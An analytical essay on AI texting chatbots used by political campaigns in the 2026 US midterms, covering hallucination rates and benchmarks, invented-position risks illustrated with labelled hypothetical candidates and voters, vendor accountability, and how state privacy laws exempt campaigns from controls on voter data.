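Wrong dates and polling places do more harm to the voter. General-purpose chatbots were making such mistakes well before those McQue reported on the eve of the 2026 midterms. Burke (2024) reported in *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* that AI experts and a bipartisan group of election officials had found popular chatbots giving false information that threatened to disenfranchise voters. A later study covered by CyberScoop found "real progress", but the chatbots linked to a state election website less than 40 per cent of the time. The study treated that link as the most important measure of usefulness to voters.

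A campaign could do much better than 40 per cent without a better model. When somebody asks where to vote, the software can bypass the LLM and send a prewritten message with a link to the election office.

Conversations also drift away from the campaign's documents. A voter who starts with hospital funding may move on to a local factory closure and then to last night's game, and the further she gets from the documents, the more the model relies on its training. Staff can tell the bot to decline such questions. If they don't, the voter can't tell when its answers stop coming from approved material, because she has never seen that material and the replies sound equally confident throughout.

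Some people will also try to goad a bot into writing something offensive, which is part of Nathan Rifkin's objection to the technology. LLMs tend to follow the tone and assumptions of a conversation, and instructing them not to reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. A vendor can also have the software end a conversation that turns abusive. But a bot can embarrass a candidate without being goaded. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution imagined the Dean Machine, Clark Dean's website chatbot in Georgia, making a misstep on abortion that went viral and hobbled the campaign "in a flash".

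### The closed-source defence

Vendors respond to these worries by saying that their bots use approved material. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that Convos relied only on its client's data, unlike LLM chatbots. CBS News, however, described campaign texting bots in general as LLMs loaded with approved material.

The two descriptions are compatible if Tom Carroll of Convos meant only that the facts come from the client. The radio report paraphrased this part of his explanation, so it may have lost the distinction. Deseret News also blurred the distinction by describing Convos's models as "trained entirely" on a candidate's website, past remarks or talking points.

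Carroll warns in a Campaigns & Elections opinion article that careless systems will produce "confident errors that no human ever approved". Even a bot given only approved documents can make such errors.

Limiting the bot's sources should still prevent many made-up claims, because the model doesn't have to recall facts about an obscure state senator from its training. But several things can go wrong when the bot uses a document to write a reply.

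The search may pick the wrong passage, such as Ruiz's statement on a different hospital when the voter asked about the county hospital. Or the search may find the right passage, but the model may misread it. Suppose Ruiz voted against an amendment that would have cut the hospital's budget. The record shows a "no" next to the name of the hospital bill, and the persona writes, "I voted against the hospital bill."

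Approved documents can also be out of date. In October, the bot could repeat the line "early voting starts next Monday" from a page that staff uploaded in September. Voters' questions can contain errors too. If someone asks, "Why did you vote to close the hospital?", the model may explain a vote that never took place. When the documents don't cover a question, the model may answer with what a candidate like Ruiz would probably think. Instructing a bot to pack its replies with facts makes it more persuasive but also gives it more chances to be wrong.

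### The Associated Press test of Ashley

The Associated Press tested Ashley, Shamaine Daniels's AI phone caller, in December 2023. Ashley clearly and correctly explained Daniels's positions on affordable health care and education reform. It also handled pointed questions about election integrity and about Scott Perry, the Republican who held the seat. But when the conversation turned to snacks, it described Cheetos as "known for being both delicious and health-conscious". The Canadian site iNFOnews carried the full story that Swenson summarized.

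Ilya Mouzykantskii, Civox's chief executive, called the mistake fascinating but "not representative" of voters' experiences. He said his team had tested Ashley much more on politics than on food. This is a fair defence, since views on food matter little in choosing a member of Congress. But it also means that the bot was most reliable on the questions its makers had thought to ask, and voters can easily think of others.

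The test was a single demonstration, so it can't provide an error rate. It is also out of date, because Ashley combined more than 20 AI models from 2023, and vendors could buy far better models by 2026.

### How often current models guess

In November 2025, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a test of what AI models remember and whether they make things up. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three of the models tested at the time were more likely to state something false (hallucinate) than to answer correctly. A year later, the leading models gave far more right answers than wrong ones, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

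The models still differed greatly in how often they guessed when they did not know. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Gemini models ran at their "high" setting and the others at maximum effort.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Published |
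|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calculates the rate by dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to get right, including those it declined or only partly answered. A rate of 50 per cent therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly. Of the remaining 42 in every hundred, it answered 11 per cent wrongly, or between four and five questions.

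Claude Opus 5.5 had an overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50 per cent. By the same arithmetic, that implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per hundred questions. It got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The more cautious model is probably the better choice for a campaign texting bot. The campaign's documents supply most of the facts, so the bot mainly needs to recognise when a fact is missing. But few campaigns could have chosen Gemini 4 Carbon for the midterms, because Google was offering it only to selected users six days before the election. The GPT-6.2 figures came out two weeks after the polls closed. A vendor that answers thousands of texts may also prefer a cheaper model or a lower effort setting than those in the table.

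These tests measure what the model can recall without documents. The software behind Ruiz's bot can put her voting record in the prompt, so a figure of 50 per cent would badly exaggerate how often the bot gets that record wrong. The figures are a better guide to what might happen when the documents don't contain the answer and the instructions don't tell the model to say so.

Giving a bot source documents doesn't completely solve the problem, though. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of 120 legal tasks and checks each piece of work against the documents supplied for the task. Work that contains a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the other requirements. The firm presumably has that rule because models sometimes stray from their sources. Legal work is much longer and harder than a text about property tax, so the results wouldn't transfer directly to campaign bots.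 None of the vendors' published figures measures errors.

### A bill the campaign has not addressed

Suppose Ruiz's campaign uses a candidate persona, and a voter texts, "will you vote for the post office bill?" The bill, invented for this example, would close small rural post offices and spend the savings on home delivery. The campaign's documents don't mention it.

The bot could refuse to give a position by writing, "I haven't taken a position on that bill yet." The software can't check that claim about Ruiz, who may have come out against the bill at a town hall the night before. A more accurate refusal would be "I'm the campaign's AI, and I don't have her position on that bill." That stays true whatever Ruiz thinks, but it requires the bot to stop writing as Ruiz. A bot presented as a virtual assistant can write the same thing without awkwardness. The campaign is responsible for either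 refusal, but it has little to answer for with the accurate one, because the voter gets no answer but isn't misled.

A second option is for the bot to pass the question to staff and tell the voter that someone will get back to her. An aide asks Ruiz and replies the next day. The voter has to wait, and the campaign has to do work that it bought the bot to avoid. But staff only have to settle each question once, because they can add Ruiz's answer to the documents for later voters who ask. Responsibility is also easy to trace, since the aide wrote the reply and Ruiz decided the position. The weakness is that the software first has to recognise that the documents don't answer the question, which a model fails to do when it invents an answer.

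Or the persona could write, "No. Rural communities depend on their post offices, and I'll fight to keep them open." The documents include Ruiz's speeches on rural hospitals, and a model could easily extend that theme to post offices. The answer might be right, but Ruiz may support the bill because home delivery would help older people. The model also writes each reply afresh, so it could tell the next voter the opposite. CBS News reported that these bots can hold thousands of conversations in a day, so many people could read an invented position before anyone on the campaign did.

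Carroll says of such cases, "If AI answers a voter, the campaign owns that answer", and adds that the campaign must correct its mistakes. He is right about the campaign's responsibility to the voter. Ruiz can't reasonably tell the voter to complain to the software vendor, because the voter has no dealings with the vendor and Ruiz's campaign chose to let the software write as "I" on her behalf.

The rule is also convenient for the software's vendors, because it leaves the blame with the customer. A vendor should answer to the campaign for faults that only the vendor could have prevented, such as a search that keeps finding the wrong page or a hand-over that never happens. The campaign should answer for documents it forgot to supply or update. If an outside group runs the bot, that group takes the campaign's place.

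If the software records every reply, staff can find the people who got a false answer and text them the correct one. But the campaign can no longer text anyone who has opted out, so it could not text a correction to someone who was given the wrong polling place and then replied "stop."

### Errors nobody has reported

No specific false or offensive answer from a candidate's texting bot in the 2026 midterms appears to be public. This is modest evidence that spectacular failures were rare, because anyone who got an outrageous reply in a candidate's name would be strongly tempted to post a screenshot.

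It is much weaker evidence that the bots were accurate. A voter who reads that Ruiz opposes the post office bill will usually believe it without checking. Even if she later hears otherwise, she may assume that Ruiz changed her mind. The conversations are private, and vendors told Javaid that their clients were reluctant to go public, so reporters have had few bots to examine.

The vendors could measure the error rate themselves. If a reviewer checked 300 randomly chosen replies and found no errors, the true rate would very probably be below 1 per cent. In a programme with 10,000 replies, a rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 100 wrong answers.

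## What campaigns learn and keep

A voter's replies to a campaign texting bot can stay on file long after the conversation ends. Subtext advertises that its candidate persona, IONCandidate, saves every exchange, tags it by sentiment and adds it to the voter's file. Campaigns can then group people by what they wrote and decide what to text them next. In most states, no privacy law gives voters a right to see these records or make a campaign delete them.

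### One voter's medical bill

Suppose Carla Boone, an invented voter, gets a text from a persona of Ellen Ruiz, the invented state senator, asking which issue matters most to her. Boone replies that her husband had heart surgery in March, they owe the hospital $11,000, and she is afraid to open the mail. The persona responds sympathetically, mentions Ruiz's vote on hospital funding and asks whether the hospital has offered a payment plan. Boone answers that it has and that they have already missed a payment.

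A volunteer who had this conversation might write "health care" next to Boone's name. Software can keep every word and add labels. Judging by the features that vendors advertise, Boone's entry might look like this:

| What the file holds | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Name, address, age, phone number | Public records and bought data |
| The whole conversation, with dates and times | The texting software |
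| Topic: health care costs | Automatic tag |
| Sentiment: worried | Automatic tag |
| Support: leaning towards Ruiz | Automatic tag |
| Group: undecided, hospital bills | The campaign's sorting rules |

The tags are guesses. If Boone had sarcastically written, "Great, another politician who cares about my hospital bill," the software might have marked her as a supporter, and she would have no way of knowing.

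Subtext contrasts "demographic proxies" with groups based on conversations. Ruiz's staff might have guessed that Boone worries about medical costs, since many 58-year-old women do, but they learned from the conversation that she does and roughly how much she owes.

In October the persona might ask Boone how her husband is doing, describe Ruiz's plan for medical debt, and ask for money. Aaron Sheeks of aKillion said in the launch statement that candidates could "turn those conversations into donation campaigns". If the software sorts people only by topic, it could ask Boone for $15 to fight hospital billing when she can't pay the hospital. The campaign could use the same record to exclude people in debt from its fundraising list, or to send them details of the hospital's financial aid, but somebody on Ruiz's staff would have to think of that and set it up.

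Mentioning the surgery probably wouldn't make the October text much more persuasive, since tailoring arguments to individuals added little in the large British experiment.

Boone may think she has told only Ruiz, who may never see the messages. Campaign staff could open them, and the software might pass such a sensitive conversation to a staff member. The messages also go through aKillion's and Subtext's systems, and through another company's if aKillion rents its model.

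### Listening to voters

Supporters see all this as the large-scale listening that Marty Santalucia of Vector Political described to Javaid. Jackson and Martin (2024), who were not selling bots, argued in *Forget Deepfakes* that this use of AI might matter more in politics than the content AI produces. Shamaine Daniels, the Pennsylvania candidate who used the AI phone caller Ashley, told them that a two-question poll cost $15,000 in 2023 and that Ashley cost her much less. Ashley could also ask open-ended questions. Nobody would have had time to read the transcripts during a campaign, but AI could condense them into a short list of things to do. Daniels thought that having such a tool in earlier races might have made her platform very different.

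Her account is the most attractive version of the listening argument because both the candidate and the voter change their minds. But it was a prediction, and Ashley's longest conversation at that point had lasted about three minutes. Two Democratic consultants, Mike Nellis and Roy Moskowitz, told Jackson and Martin that many existing tools for tracking opinion and targeting voters were poor and prone to error.

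One reason to take the comparison with deepfakes seriously is that records of a conversation last longer than its persuasive effect, which faded in the experiment with champion debaters. Boone's account of her missed payment would be just as detailed at the next election. It might not help a candidate win, though, since researchers still disagree about how well targeting works.

Jackson and Martin also warned that AI lets campaigns collect data from conversations they once had no practical way to record, including in state and local races, where they rarely have good information. A city council candidate who uses a bot to find out what a neighbourhood wants could also end up with records of her neighbours' debts.

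Most of the benefits of listening don't require such a file. A summary of common questions and frustrations, like the ones Tom Carroll of Convos described to Deseret News, doesn't need names. The description of his interview on Digital Politics with Karen Jagoda, *Using AI-Powered Text Messaging Platform to Scale Interactive Voter Engagement* (2026), presents the conversations as a way to "take the pulse" of a targeted group. If 400 people complain about hospital bills, Ruiz can change her platform without knowing that Boone is one of them. She needs Boone's name only to contact her again. That might help Boone if an aide knows of a fund she could use, but in that case the persona could ask Boone whether she wants a call.

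Campaigns kept notes on individual voters long before they had bots. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, they gather information at doorsteps and rallies and sort voters into categories such as "supporter" and "undecided". A voter can see a canvasser writing on a clipboard, but a text from Ruiz arrives on the same screen as texts from Boone's sister. Carroll himself wrote in Campaigns & Elections that texting "works because it feels direct". The strongest point made by critics of the data collection is that people who feel they are in a private exchange reveal things they would not write on a campaign's survey form.

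No publicly quoted message from a 2026 texting bot, including the Defend Our Courts text in Wisconsin Public Radio's report, told voters that their answers would be stored. Convos's advice on disclosure, as Campaigns & Elections described it, covered the use of AI but not the storage of answers. Subtext told potential customers about the data capture, but its announcement does not mention telling voters. The full messages may have linked to a privacy policy, though few people would open one before answering a text.

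One likely reason Ashley told people about the recording is that Pennsylvania generally requires everyone on a phone call to consent to being recorded, whereas anyone who receives a text already has a copy of it.

### Why privacy laws mostly miss campaigns

HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, would not protect what Boone wrote, because it binds hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them, and she told a campaign herself. Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Jackson and Martin thought one that covered campaigns and political action committees would do much to regulate AI-assisted listening.

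Some states have general laws that typically let people see, correct and delete the data an organisation holds about them. Ifrah Law's *U.S. Privacy Law Update by State* (2026) lists 24 such states, and 20 of the laws were in force by the midterms. Their treatment of nonprofits is the best starting point for working out which ones reach campaigns:

| Treatment of nonprofits | States with laws in force by November 2026 |
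|---|---|
| Exempt | California, Connecticut, Florida, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Montana, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Virginia |
| Only a few kinds exempt | Delaware, Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon |
| Covered | Colorado |
| Unclear | New Jersey |

Whether a campaign counts as a nonprofit depends on each state's definition. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-575. Definitions* counts any "political organization" as a nonprofit, and the next section exempts nonprofits from the whole privacy act. Connecticut exempts candidate, party and political committees by name, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year*. The Connecticut amendments take effect on 1 July, four months before the election, according to WilmerHale's *Connecticut Amends Its Data Privacy Act to Increase Data Protections* (2026).

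Colorado's data privacy law covers nonprofits that handle the data of 100,000 or more residents in a year, and a congressional campaign with a file on its whole district could easily pass that number. *Understanding the Privacy Practices of Political Campaigns* (2024), a research poster on campaign websites, is therefore too sweeping when it states that no data privacy law regulates campaigns, because they are nonprofits.

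But Ifrah Law's list does not include Wisconsin, West Virginia or Georgia, where Defend Our Courts, Ace Parsi and Clark Dean used their bots. So none of the best-known cases of 2026 took place in a state with a general privacy law.

Connecticut now treats information about medical treatment as sensitive, Kim explains in *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*. If Boone lived there and told a company's shopping app about her surgery, the company would generally need her consent to use that information, and she could ask to see what it had inferred about her. Because of the exemption, Ruiz's campaign could store the same story, tag it and refuse to show her the tags.

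The exemptions don't automatically cover vendors, which are ordinary businesses. Virginia law distinguishes a "controller", which decides what to do with data, from a "processor", which handles data on someone else's behalf. A vendor that only ran Ruiz's bot would be a processor for an exempt client. If it used Boone's messages to improve a product for other customers, it would look more like a controller, and the law could apply if it held data on at least 100,000 Virginians.

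Alabama's new privacy law, which takes effect in May 2027, goes further in protecting the industry. DLA Piper's *Alabama becomes 21st state to enact comprehensive privacy law* (2026) reports that the law exempts parties, campaign committees and political action committees, as well as businesses that sell data mainly to them. Legislators added the exemption to avoid possible conflicts with the First Amendment.

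Political consultants have lobbied for such exemptions. Their trade association, the AAPC, asked legislators in *Safeguarding Free Speech in the Data Age* (2025) to exempt political committees, advocacy groups and the companies that serve them. It also opposed laws that limit data collection to what an organisation needs, arguing that restrictions on collecting and keeping data undermine free speech.

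The association has a point, since a campaign can't seek out undecided voters without knowing who they are. Its fear that opponents would overwhelm a campaign with mass-produced privacy requests is also realistic, especially in the last week of a race. Still, deleting Boone's conversation at her request would leave Ruiz free to express any opinion to anyone. A law could limit bulk requests and still give Boone the right to have her conversation deleted.

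In March 2026, Maine's Senate voted 18 to 16 to exempt political organisations from a proposed privacy law, the Sun Journal reported. Senator Anne Carney, who proposed the exemption, cited free speech. Joe Baldacci, a fellow Democrat then running for Congress, objected, "If we're going to pass a law, we need to live by it." Governor Janet Mills said she "wasn't excited" about the exemption, the paper later reported, and the House then rejected the whole bill 80 to 68.

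### Other campaigns and later models

Campaigns often share voters' information with one another. The EFF quotes the privacy policy of Adam Schiff's Senate campaign, which allowed sharing with candidates and groups "that we believe have similar political viewpoints". William & Mary's *Your Personal Data is Political* (2024) describes a study of campaign websites which found that campaigns often kept private data for an unspecified time and were likely to share it with other campaigns or sell it after the election. Both sources deal mainly with contact details and website data, but if a campaign keeps a conversation in the voter file, it could share that conversation along with the rest of Boone's entry.

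Some privacy policies could mislead voters into thinking that their replies to campaign texts are confidential. In the *Privacy Policy* on its website, the Ramsey campaign for governor promises not to share "text messaging originator opt-in data and consent" with third parties, apart from vendors and consultants working for it. The *Privacy Policy* of CampaignSidekick, which sells campaign software, uses nearly the same phrase. The phrase refers to the record that someone agreed to get texts, not to what they wrote afterwards. The Ramsey policy also bars sharing "mobile information" for marketing, but it is unclear whether that term includes messages.

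Diankha Linear, chief executive of Community, a platform that public figures use to text their followers, told Nagpaul (2024) that the company never sells the content of people's texts or shares it with advertisers. Subtext's announcement of IONCandidate contains no comparable commitment and no date for deleting conversations.

Subtext tells customers that "the more conversations the platform has, the smarter the targeting and engagement becomes." In the announcement, "the platform" could mean Ruiz's own account, in which case the claim may only mean that her voter file fills up. It could also mean the product that all clients share, and Boone's messages could then help the next candidate who buys it.

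Later campaigns can use what an earlier one learned even if they get no names from it. After his race, Kloiber, the Kentucky Democrat who sent voters AI-written letters, used his experience to start a company with his friend Szczygielski. He wrote in *Personalized Voter Outreach Can Be the Difference Maker in ’26*, published in Campaigns & Elections, that their software can "enrich the often-thin data campaigns already have".

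Training a new model on voters' replies would make those replies harder to erase. Deleting Boone's old messages stops a bot from looking them up, but it doesn't remove their influence on a model that has already trained on them. Models also occasionally reproduce passages from their training data. The vendors' announcements don't show whether they train models this way.

Connecticut now requires some organisations, but not campaigns, to disclose whether they use personal data to train LLMs. ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* describes a similar requirement in a Vermont law that takes effect in 2028. Neither state's rule bans such training.

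Ruiz could resolve much of this by requiring vendors in her contracts to delete the conversations after the election and barring them from using voters' messages for anything else. Boone has no contract with them. She can reply "stop" to end the texts, but her account of the surgery will stay in the file.
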